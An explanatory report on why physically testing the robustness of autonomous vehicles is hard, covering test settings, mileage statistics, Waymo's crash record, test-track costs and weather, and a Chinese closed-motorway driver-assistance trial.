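# Legal and practical barriers to physically testing the robustness of autonomous vehicles and other embodied AI systems

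## What does it mean to test the robustness of a machine that moves among people?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which computers steer, brake and accelerate using data from cameras and other sensors. It is one kind of embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a robot or a drone. Robustness is such a system's ability to keep performing safely under unusual, degraded or hostile conditions. To test robustness physically, engineers put the real machine into a difficult situation and record what it does. They need a vehicle, somewhere to drive it, trained people and often official permission. If the machine fails, it may hurt someone.

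Researchers often give these burdens as their reason for testing driving software in simulators. Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, a tool that searches simulated drives for near misses. They write that physical testing is important but has "severe time, resource, and legal limitations". This report examines how far that is true, and for which tests. The only support they cite is an earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), where the corresponding sentence lists "severe time, space and cost constraints" but no legal ones, so evidence for the legal limits has to come from elsewhere.

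What a test must cover also depends on who is driving. Driver assistance steers, brakes or warns while a human remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task without human supervision, at least within its operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and times its makers designed it for). The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) counts levels 1 and 2 as assistance and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, though level 3 still relies on a backup driver. If driver assistance overlooks a hazard, the human may still brake. A driverless van has nobody to do that, so a test has to cover everything the van does after missing the hazard.

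### Snow, mud and stickers

Suppose a driverless delivery van has trouble reading a stop sign on a residential street. If snow partly covers the sign, the cause is natural variation, which also includes low sun and vehicles of unfamiliar shape. If there is mud on the camera lens or a knock has misaligned the camera, the cause is degraded hardware. If someone has put stickers on the sign to make software misread it, the cause is deliberate interference.

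Attackers can interfere with an autonomous vehicle without touching a road sign. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks on a vehicle's surroundings, such as altered road markings or patterned clothing, from attacks on its sensors. An attacker can fire a laser into a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to make it detect objects that aren't there or miss ones that are, or disturb a camera with infrared light, sound or electromagnetic signals.

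*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that software already misreads some ordinary stop signs and some signs are missing altogether, so designers must build vehicles that cope with an undetected sign whether or not an attacker exists. That is a good reason to test the response of the whole vehicle, but attacks and natural causes such as weather are not interchangeable as test conditions, because only an attacker searches for the pattern that does the most harm.

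An experiment by Stocco and colleagues shows that two driving networks can perform almost equally under ordinary image corruptions and very differently under adversarial ones. They drove a one-sixteenth-scale car around a track while software altered its camera images. Under ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog, a network called DAVE-2 kept the car on the track in 29 of 95 runs and another, Chauffeur, in 27. Under patterns computed to force a wrong turn, DAVE-2 failed all 12 runs and Chauffeur completed all 12.

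### From camera image to brake

Engineers usually divide the driving task among several pieces of software. Localisation works out where the van is on a digital map, which may itself list traffic signs. Perception turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects. A detector marks objects in each camera frame, and a tracker links the detections over time, so that a sign stays on the list even when the detector misses it in a few frames. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking. The van moves, the cameras record a new view, and the cycle repeats. Some developers replace most of this chain with an end-to-end system, a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands.

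The best-known stop-sign experiments tested an image classifier, which is only a small part of a self-driving system. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers used a smartphone camera, cropped the images to the sign by hand, and used no self-driving vehicle.

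In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three published attacks of this type, used against four object detectors, would make a car drive through a junction. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. Then they fed those rates into a simulator running a tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, and standard controllers. The most effective attack succeeded against its detector in 71% of cases, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

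The tracker explains most of this. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and in one pairing of attack and detector the software still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If the misses are independent, three in a row happen less than once in a thousand times (0.096³ ≈ 0.0009), and a tracker can bridge gaps that short.

Wang and colleagues dropped detections at random at the measured rate, which assumes that misses are independent. That assumption is generous, because snow that hides half a sign hides it in every frame, and the tracker may then have nothing to carry forward. The protection also weakens when attacks are designed with the whole driving system in mind. When Wang and colleagues redesigned their attacks this way, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

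Errors in later stages of the driving software have fewer stages after them to correct them. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of attacks on driving software, cites an estimate that an attack on camera detection alone can succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect tracking. It adds that mistakes in prediction or planning affect driving decisions more directly.

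One part can also make another part's error worse. In simulations of Apollo, Naziri and colleagues found that when a neighbouring vehicle edged into the car's lane, the planner tended to produce a sharp avoiding path, and the car wobbled as the control software followed it. The wobble could grow until the car left the lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench that the perception software had not consistently detected. Testing any one of these parts alone would probably have missed the crash.

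Testing an image classifier does not show how the whole vehicle will behave. Stocco and colleagues call this model-level testing and object that it feeds the network isolated images, whereas on the road each steering decision changes the next image and small errors can add up. Fernández Llorca and colleagues similarly argue that security audits of individual components give insight into each one but no guarantee about the system they form. Curran and colleagues complain that studies of sensor attacks rarely establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous. Component tests are still worth running because they are cheap and help locate faults.

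### The ladder of test settings

Developers can test the van, or parts of it, in six kinds of setting. In settings further down the table, more of the test is real and the tester controls less of it.

| Setting | What is real | What is simulated or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The software under test and sensor recordings from earlier drives | Nothing, but the software's decisions cannot change the recording |
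| Software simulation | The driving software | The vehicle, its sensors, the road and everyone on it |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some of the van's own computers, controllers or sensors | The vehicle's motion, the road and everyone on it |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, on a test bench or an empty site | Some or all of the surroundings |
| Closed track | The vehicle, its sensors, the road surface and the weather | Other road users, who are staff, dummies or remotely controlled targets |
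| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

Engineers can replay recorded footage of a snowy stop sign to check whether the software recognizes it, but they cannot learn whether the van would have stopped. A simulator makes the test closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. When the simulated van brakes, the simulated camera shows the sign from the van's new position. Engineers can repeat the approach to the sign thousands of times without endangering anyone, but the brakes and snow are simulated, so a real van might behave differently.

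Hardware in the loop adds some of the van's equipment to that test. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes the benefit as bringing real hardware states and real software execution into a controlled setting. The test can then show the van braking late because a processor responded late under load.

*From Code to Road* (2026) divides vehicle-in-the-loop tests into those in which the vehicle drives on a physical road and those in which it stays on a laboratory test bench, which takes less space and is easier to repeat. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a driving version around a small-scale car. A simulator generated the sensor data, the driving software responded, the physical car moved, and tracking cameras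 sent its position back to the simulator for the next image. In a mixed-reality variant, they inserted virtual obstacles into the real camera images. Testers could use this method to check whether a delivery van brakes for a virtual snow-covered sign in an empty car park.

Small-scale cars stand slightly to one side of the ladder. Their motors and sensors are real, but their weight and speed are not those of a van. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) explains their appeal: full-scale testing takes so much space and infrastructure that it is impractical for early or frequent tests. (The names of the rungs vary too. Stocco and colleagues use "hardware in the loop" for driving any physical car.)

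Closed-track tests use real tyres, brakes and snow, but a dummy stands in for the pedestrian. On a public road, the pedestrians are real too, and engineers no longer choose when one steps out. Any test short of the public road leaves some reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Much of the research on that gap involves no vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) covers 76 studies that used a full-size vehicle and 91 that used no hardware or did not specify any.

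Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, and eight of them described testing at several of these levels. They chose each setting for the evidence it could supply and returned to earlier ones when the software or scenarios changed. Two stressed moving suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are costly, slow and potentially hazardous, but physical tests were still necessary for examining hardware behaviour, delays or sensor effects. The sample is small and seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, so the study shows how some companies work but not how common the practice is.

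### The van at the stop sign

To test whether the van is robust at that junction, a tester must first consider whether the stop sign is there at all and, if it is, how much of it is covered, which part, and with what. The tester must also account for the van's distance and angle from the sign, the light, the weather, any dirt on the lens, the van's speed, load and brakes, and the grip of the road. The van's map matters too. If it lists the stop sign, the van may halt correctly even when the sign is buried in snow, and the tester would learn nothing about the camera, so some runs should use a map without that entry. Cross traffic, a cyclist or a car close behind would each change what counts as a safe stop.

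The simplest measure, used by Wang and colleagues, is the share of runs in which the vehicle passes the stop line. This is not enough by itself, because a van that brakes for every red object would score perfectly, so the tester must also count stops where there was no sign. A van that stops in time by braking violently also endangers anyone following it. Recording when the software first detected the sign, when braking began and how hard the van braked helps show which part of the system failed. But an employee of a testing service told Song and colleagues that fitting a vehicle with cameras, positioning units and equipment to read its internal data can require considerable engineering before the first run.

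In a test, the van would normally carry a safety driver, a trained person who takes control when the system fails. The failure that the test is meant to provoke could hurt this driver and any staff beside the track. On a public street, it could also hurt people crossing, who may not know that a test is under way. A covered stop sign can mislead human drivers too, so someone has to guard the junction during the test and clean the sign afterwards.

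Six test conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations. Stocco and colleagues needed about five minutes for each physical run of their small car on an 11-metre track. At that pace, running every combination once would take about 1,300 hours, and one run per combination would usually miss a failure that occurs one time in a hundred.

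## How many miles would physical testing alone need?

Instead of listing all 15,625 combinations of conditions, the van's developers could drive it on public roads until it has encountered enough of them in ordinary traffic. They could count the miles and crashes and compare the result with the record of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) call this perhaps the most logical way to assess safety and calculate how far the vehicles would have to drive.

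### Driving without a single failure

The most favourable case is a vehicle that never fails during the test. If r is the probability of a failure, here a death, in any one mile, the chance of completing that mile without a failure is 1 − r. If every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles, the chance of completing n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn).

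Now suppose that r sits right at the highest level the tester would accept. A clean record could still happen by luck, so the tester keeps driving until luck of that kind has a probability of only 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

n = 2.996 / r

After n miles without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below r. In 2013, US road crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Putting r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagine 100 vehicles driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 mph. This fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to reach the total. Google's fleet had 55 vehicles at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

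A death during the test would lengthen it without proving the vehicle worse than a human driver. With one death, rn has to reach 4.74 instead of 2.996, which raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Accepting lower confidence would shorten the test. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough, though few people would accept that standard where deaths are concerned.

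The same formula works for staged tests, counting runs instead of miles. To show that the van fails at a snow-covered stop sign in fewer than one approach in a hundred, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. At five minutes a run, the pace of the small car that Stocco and colleagues tested, one combination of conditions would take about 25 hours, and all 15,625 combinations would take about 44 years.

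### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate requires observing failures, and the estimate becomes more precise as more are observed. Kalra and Paddock show that an estimate within 20% of the true rate, at 95% confidence, requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. For a vehicle with the same fatality rate as human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

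Their last question is how far a vehicle that really is 20% safer than human drivers must go to show that it is safer at all. If h is the human rate and a is the vehicle's, the distance is

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For deaths, the test requires about 11 billion miles. Dropping the 80% requirement reduces that to 5 billion, but the test would then miss a real improvement half the time.

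| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
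| A vehicle 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The years assume the hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles. Results in the bottom row depend heavily on the size of the improvement. If the vehicle is 5% safer, the distance for deaths grows to 215 billion miles. If it causes 80% fewer deaths, an exact calculation with the same confidence and chance of detection gives about 580 million miles. The 11 billion figure is therefore the distance needed to prove a modest gain, although people often quote it as a fixed requirement for proving safety.

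Exposing an unsafe vehicle takes far fewer miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from simulation and track tests that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A few thousand miles of supervised driving would have exposed the problem. A minimum test mileage such as California's can catch a system like that, but it cannot show that a good system is as safe as a human driver.

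### Why robustness needs more miles

The calculations so far treat every mile as equally informative, but robustness depends on how a vehicle performs in particular conditions. If a condition occurs in a fraction f of ordinary driving, collecting n miles of it takes n / f miles in total. Suppose that 1% of a van's miles are snowy. Showing that its death rate in snow is below the average human rate would take 275 million snowy miles, or 27.5 billion miles of ordinary driving. The developer can reduce this total by sending the van somewhere snowy, but it can't seek out events whose location it can't predict, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

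An overall failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. If a vehicle is 100 times more dangerous than usual in one mile out of every thousand, its overall rate rises by only about 10%.

Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem and distinguishes it from the older "curse of dimensionality". Driving software also faces the older problem, because the number of possible situations grows explosively with the number of conditions that can vary, as it did at the stop sign.

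In an earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) calculate how the rarity of dangerous events affects training. Engineers improve a driving network by estimating how small changes to its internal settings would affect its performance. Uneventful miles contribute nothing to that estimate on average, but they add random noise. If a proportion ρ of the data is informative, and the noise is about as large in uneventful miles as in dangerous ones, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that discards the uneventful miles. With one informative sample in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The equal-noise assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's settings are still close to random, so the factor is more an illustration than a measurement.

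Keeping only the dangerous data is difficult because someone has to decide which data those are. Crash recordings are not enough, because the network must also learn from near misses that it handled well. Even a crash recording may begin with several uninformative seconds. Each improvement in the software also makes informative events rarer, so the next improvement is harder to verify.

Software updates add another difficulty, because the formulas apply only if the same system drove every mile. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has said it drives over four million miles a week. A software release that stayed in service for six weeks would therefore cover about 24 million miles. If nobody died in those miles, we could conclude only that the release kills fewer than 12.5 people per 100 million miles, a limit about eleven times the human rate.

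Most software updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so discarding all earlier evidence after each one would be too strict, but counting all of it is generous because changing one line of code can introduce a new fault. Waymo combines miles from different software releases, arguing that separating them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles.

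### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million early in July. It could drive the 161 million miles in their injury comparison in about nine months, compared with more than seven years for their hypothetical fleet. The 11 billion miles in their fatality comparison would still take over fifty years.

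Driving 275 million miles would settle the question of deaths only if nobody died, and the required mileage also depends on the benchmark. Human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, excluding freeways, according to figures compiled for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). With that rate as the benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo considers its mileage too small to test fatal crashes separately, so it combines them with serious-injury crashes. It counts 95% fewer of these crashes than its human benchmark predicts, which works out to about 3 instead of 58.

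The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's most recent general crash comparison in a journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from mandatory federal reports, with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury.

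A later analysis by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, extends the record to 127 million miles and adjusts the human benchmark for the hour and the day. The adjustment matters because Waymo drives a lot late at night, when human drivers crash more. Waymo's cars had crashes with any injury 82% less often than human drivers (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). The reduction was 86% for airbag deployments (80% to 93%) and 90% for serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

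Both of those studies come from Waymo's own researchers, but Teoh and two colleagues at IIHS reached a similar result using a different method. Automated vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely mention to the police, so the IIHS researchers read accounts of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

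The apparent size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure is a plain average over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the first benchmark and 76% fewer than the second, though the two comparisons cover different periods.

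Empty cars explain part of the drop in injury crashes, since they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

### Did the miles come before deployment?

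Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Teoh and colleagues, its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. Even if none of them had crashed, the zero-failure formula would have put the upper limit on their crash rate at about 4,000 per 100 million miles, more than twenty times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's table. Waymo's cars drove 70,000 driverless miles in their first year in San Francisco (2022) and 140,000 in their first year in Los Angeles (2023). Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles more than two years after the Phoenix launch.

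Waymo had also driven many miles with safety drivers, but those miles test the software and the human together. When a safety driver takes over, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done alone. Waymo describes its crash record as a check after deployment, not as the evidence that justified its launches. It says it approves each release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

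Fleets have therefore outgrown the test driving that Kalra and Paddock described, but their conclusion still holds. They argued that developers could not drive enough miles to demonstrate safety before releasing the vehicles to the public, and Waymo collected nearly all of its driverless miles after that release. They also expected pilot studies to become an essential step before widespread use, which roughly fits Waymo's early years in Phoenix. Waymo now has statistical proof for injuries, but getting it depended on passengers riding in its cars and other people sharing the road with them before that proof existed.

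### What a low crash rate leaves open

Waymo's record describes the average mile in the cities where it operates. None of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow, so the record contains practically no evidence about how its cars respond to a snow-covered stop sign. It contains little more evidence about rain. Only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for wet roads because they had no mileage figures for them.

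Crash rates for small subgroups are imprecise because they rest on few crashes. The IIHS study found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far lower or far higher than that of human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo had driven least, its rate was 3% above that of human drivers on the basis of two crashes. More driving can resolve such cases. Waymo's latest figures, which count only crashes with injuries, show 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark. But many of the conditions that matter for robustness arise less often than cyclists, who are on city streets every day, so testing them on the road would take more miles.

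Waymo's freeway driving had a weakness that the crash figures could not have revealed. Sataua reports that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Six days after the Burlingame incident, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

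According to Waymo, these failures caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a crash count. The published comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. The incidents do not contradict the 82% reduction in injury crashes, but a regulator who looked only at that figure would have had no warning of the problem.

The mileage approach works worst for deliberate attacks. Its formulas are valid only if failures occur at a roughly stable rate, but an attacker who finds a sticker pattern that causes failures can use it at every junction in a city on the same morning. Past mileage can't predict how often such attacks will happen, so testers have to stage them. For one known attack under one set of conditions, 299 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but an attacker could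 use a pattern that those runs didn't test.

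## What space, staff and equipment does a physical test need?

Engineers staging the stop-sign test need a junction they can close to everyone else. On a public street, they might also break laws on altered signs or radio signals. A closed track avoids most of these problems, but Fremont, Kim and colleagues warn in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that track testing "can be very expensive, labor-intensive, and time-consuming to set up". Their own test of a car meeting a pedestrian at a junction took eight people half a day to set up and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

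### What goes onto the track

The vehicle's recording equipment must timestamp sensor data, software decisions and braking using the same clock. Otherwise, engineers can't tell whether the vehicle stopped late because its camera missed a sign or because its brakes responded slowly.

The other road users must be objects that a van can hit safely. The American Center for Mobility's *Offerings & Services* lists a soft target on a self-propelled platform among the equipment at its Michigan test site. This kind of target is a light, car-shaped shell that breaks apart on impact, on a platform low enough for a car to drive over. It must resemble a car to every sensor, with a realistic outline for the camera, echo for the radar and surface for the lidar. A cardboard pedestrian might look convincing to a camera but return almost no radar echo, so if the van hit it, the cause might be the cardboard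 rather than a fault in the van.

Releasing a pedestrian dummy at the right moment requires knowing the van's position precisely. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so test sites add a fixed receiver at a known point, which measures the error and sends corrections to the van. This method, called real-time kinematic positioning, reduces the error to a few centimetres. A computer can then release the dummy when the van reaches a chosen distance. At 30 mph the van travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so releasing the dummy a tenth of a second late leaves the van 1.3 metres less room to stop. Wang and colleagues' simulated car needed only about 15 metres to brake from that speed. In tests where a human would normally control the speed, a robot can press the pedals the same way each time.

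The equipment also limits which scenarios can be tested. Fremont and colleagues wanted a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing, but to make the test workable on the track, they fixed the starting positions and had the dummy move in a straight line.

The crew needs a safety driver, someone to operate the targets, someone to watch the track and stop the test, and someone to check the recordings before the next run. The crew also has to reassemble the target after a collision.

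### Renting a track

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor, covers 32 acres, including about 16 acres of roads, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *University of Michigan's 'Mock city' serves as real-life proving ground* (2019). Since November 2025, Mcity has charged $8,652 a day for the whole track, $1,760 a day for one of its vehicles and $163 an hour for a driver, according to its *How to schedule time on the test track*. Members, startups, government agencies and outside universities pay about half as much. Outside users must first sign a track agreement and submit proof of liability insurance.

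GoMentum Station in Concord, California, is far larger. Fremont and colleagues describe 2,100 acres with 19 miles of road, 48 junctions and eight test zones. Contra Costa Transportation Authority's *Secretary of Transportation Pete Buttigieg Visits Groundbreaking Vehicle Testing Facility* (2022) gives the size as 5,000 acres, apparently counting more of the former naval weapons station where the track stands. The site includes two 1,400-foot tunnels, railway crossings, potholes and a miniature city.

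GoMentum still operates. The regional branch of the motoring organisation AAA took it over from the county transportation authority and was still managing it in 2022. In June 2026 the authority's director, Haile (2026), in *Advancing Accessible Autonomous Mobility*, described it as owned and operated by the authority, which uses it to train test-vehicle operators, among other things. News24-680's *Concord, Navy To Review Financial Agreement For Reuse Project* (2026) reports that the city and the US Navy have agreed a price for about 2,422 acres of the surrounding former weapons station, which the city plans to redevelop.

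The Swedish test site AstaZero is open to anyone. AstaZero's *Proving Ground Center* describes garages for ten cars and two 25-metre lorries, a crane and a surface for calibrating motion sensors, all available for short or long rental, but gives no prices.

### Waiting for rain

None of these sites can produce bad weather on demand, and natural weather rarely repeats itself closely enough for a fair comparison. Meteorologists measure fog by visibility, roughly the distance over which it removes 95% of the light in a beam. A lidar pulse has to travel to its target and back, so if visibility is 50 metres, a target 50 metres away returns only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of the light it would return in clear air. If visibility drops to 40 metres, as it can between two runs on the same morning, the figure falls to 0.06%, less than a quarter as much.

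Rain and fog chambers solve part of this problem. Nozzles fill a hall or tunnel with droplets while instruments monitor their density, so engineers can produce nearly the same fog repeatedly. The droplets may differ in size from natural ones, and large raindrops must fall roughly ten metres or more to reach full speed. A car at 70 mph covers 31 metres every second, so engineers can use a chamber a few tens of metres long to test whether a sensor detects a dummy, but not whether a car at motorway speed would stop for it.

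Winter test sites have enough room to drive on real snow and ice, but only for part of the year, and each run changes the surface for the next by packing it down or melting it. A test can still be unfair even if all the cars are driven in the same cold. In 2023, the Chinese car-media platform Dongchedi took 51 cars to the country's north-east to measure their battery range at −20°C. According to etnet (2023), carmakers objected that testers had repeatedly opened the doors beforehand, which makes the heating use more energy.

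Standard test programmes often treat bad weather as an extra. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), a driver-assistance protocol from south-east Asia's car-safety programme, requires favourable weather except in scenarios that specify otherwise, such as its rain test. The draft *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle* from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation puts its methods for night and special weather in an informative (non-binding) annex. Testing mainly in good weather makes sense for comparing cars, but it leaves out much of what a robustness test is meant to examine.

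Booking rules make it expensive to wait for the right weather. Mcity requires at least three business days' notice to cancel a booking of up to three days without charge, and three weeks' notice for longer bookings. A team that books a day to test in rain must still pay if the day turns out dry, unless Mcity can rebook the time.

### A budget for one junction

If the tester reduces the stop-sign problem to five factors with four levels each (snow on the sign, light, dirt on the lens, speed and road grip), there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Running each combination ten times takes 10,240 runs. At 12 minutes a run, slightly slower than Fremont and colleagues managed after setup, the driving takes 2,048 hours, or 256 eight-hour days.

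At Mcity's non-member rates, the track alone would cost about $2.2 million. A vehicle and one driver would bring the total to roughly $3 million, excluding set-up, target operators, repairs and insurance. The 2,048 hours are more than a third of the 5,596 total test hours at the American Center for Mobility in 2025, as reported by Ann Arbor SPARK (2026), a local business-development organisation.

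Even with this budget, testers learn little about any single combination. After ten successes in a row, they can be 95% confident only that the combination's failure rate is below 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Testers can save most of the money with a fractional design, a selection of combinations that spreads the levels evenly. Two four-level factors have 16 possible pairs of levels, and testers can choose 16 of the 1,024 combinations so that, for any two factors, every pair occurs exactly once. With 64 combinations, they can do the same for every set of three levels from any three factors.

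| Design | Combinations | Runs, at ten each | Eight-hour days | Mcity track fee, non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,024 | 10,240 | 256 | $2,214,912 |
| Every group of three levels | 64 | 640 | 16 | $138,432 |
| Every pair of levels | 16 | 160 | 4 | $34,608 |

The smallest design has two weaknesses. First, if the van fails only when low sun meets a slippery road, exactly one of the 16 combinations will expose the problem, but that combination also includes particular levels of snow, dirt and speed. Ten pairs of conditions could therefore explain the failure, and the tester needs more runs to find the right one. Second, if the failure requires three particular conditions at once, there is a three-in-four chance that the design never includes them together. This second weakness is serious because robustness failures often involve several difficulties at once.

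The 12-minute average also covers factors that take very different amounts of time to change. A driver can change speed immediately, but a wet road may take hours to dry. Running all the wet tests on one day saves time, but if the van does badly, the cause might be something else about that day, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

Testers can also save time by first running the cases most likely to fail. Fremont and colleagues searched a simulated copy of part of GoMentum for safe and unsafe cases, then tested representative ones on the track. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) used 6,122 simulated lane-keeping tests to train programs that predict which tests will make a car leave its lane. The programs predicted best when they used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering.

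The savings from that method are limited because the behaviour data exist only during or after a run. Engineers could reuse data from an older software version when they retest an update, but for a new scenario they would have only the less accurate predictions based on road shape. The roads in the study also had no junctions. Any method that selects likely failures also produces a biased sample. If 40 of the 100 cases judged most likely to fail do fail, engineers can use the result to find faults, but not to estimate directly how often the van fails in ordinary use.

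### Dongchedi's closed motorway

In July 2025 Dongchedi, which is backed by ByteDance, published results from one of the largest physical trials of driver assistance in China. It tested 36 models in six motorway scenarios and 26 in nine urban ones. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports that the motorway tests used a real motorway, which was closed for several days. Some carmakers restrict certain features to public roads or motorways, so those features might not have worked on a private track.

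It is unclear who authorised the closure. TechNode (2025) describes the trial as a joint evaluation with the state broadcaster CCTV, whose first social-media post also presented it that way. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that CCTV later edited the post to remove the reference to a partnership.

The six motorway scenarios were a stopped vehicle revealed when the car ahead swerved away, a construction zone, a night-time construction zone with a lorry jutting into the lane, an unlit car across two lanes at night, a vehicle merging aggressively from a slip road, and a dummy boar crossing the carriageway. Other vehicles drove alongside in most of the scenarios. None took place in heavy rain or fog.

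The cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 urban runs (44%), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). No car passed every scenario. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best on the motorway, with five passes out of six. In the city, 58% of cars stopped safely for a child running into the road. Electrek's headline figure of 216 crashes is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. Some cars missed runs because of damage, including a Mercedes that lost its radar sensor in the boar scenario. Dongchedi also entered only the best car from each brand in some of the harder scenarios.

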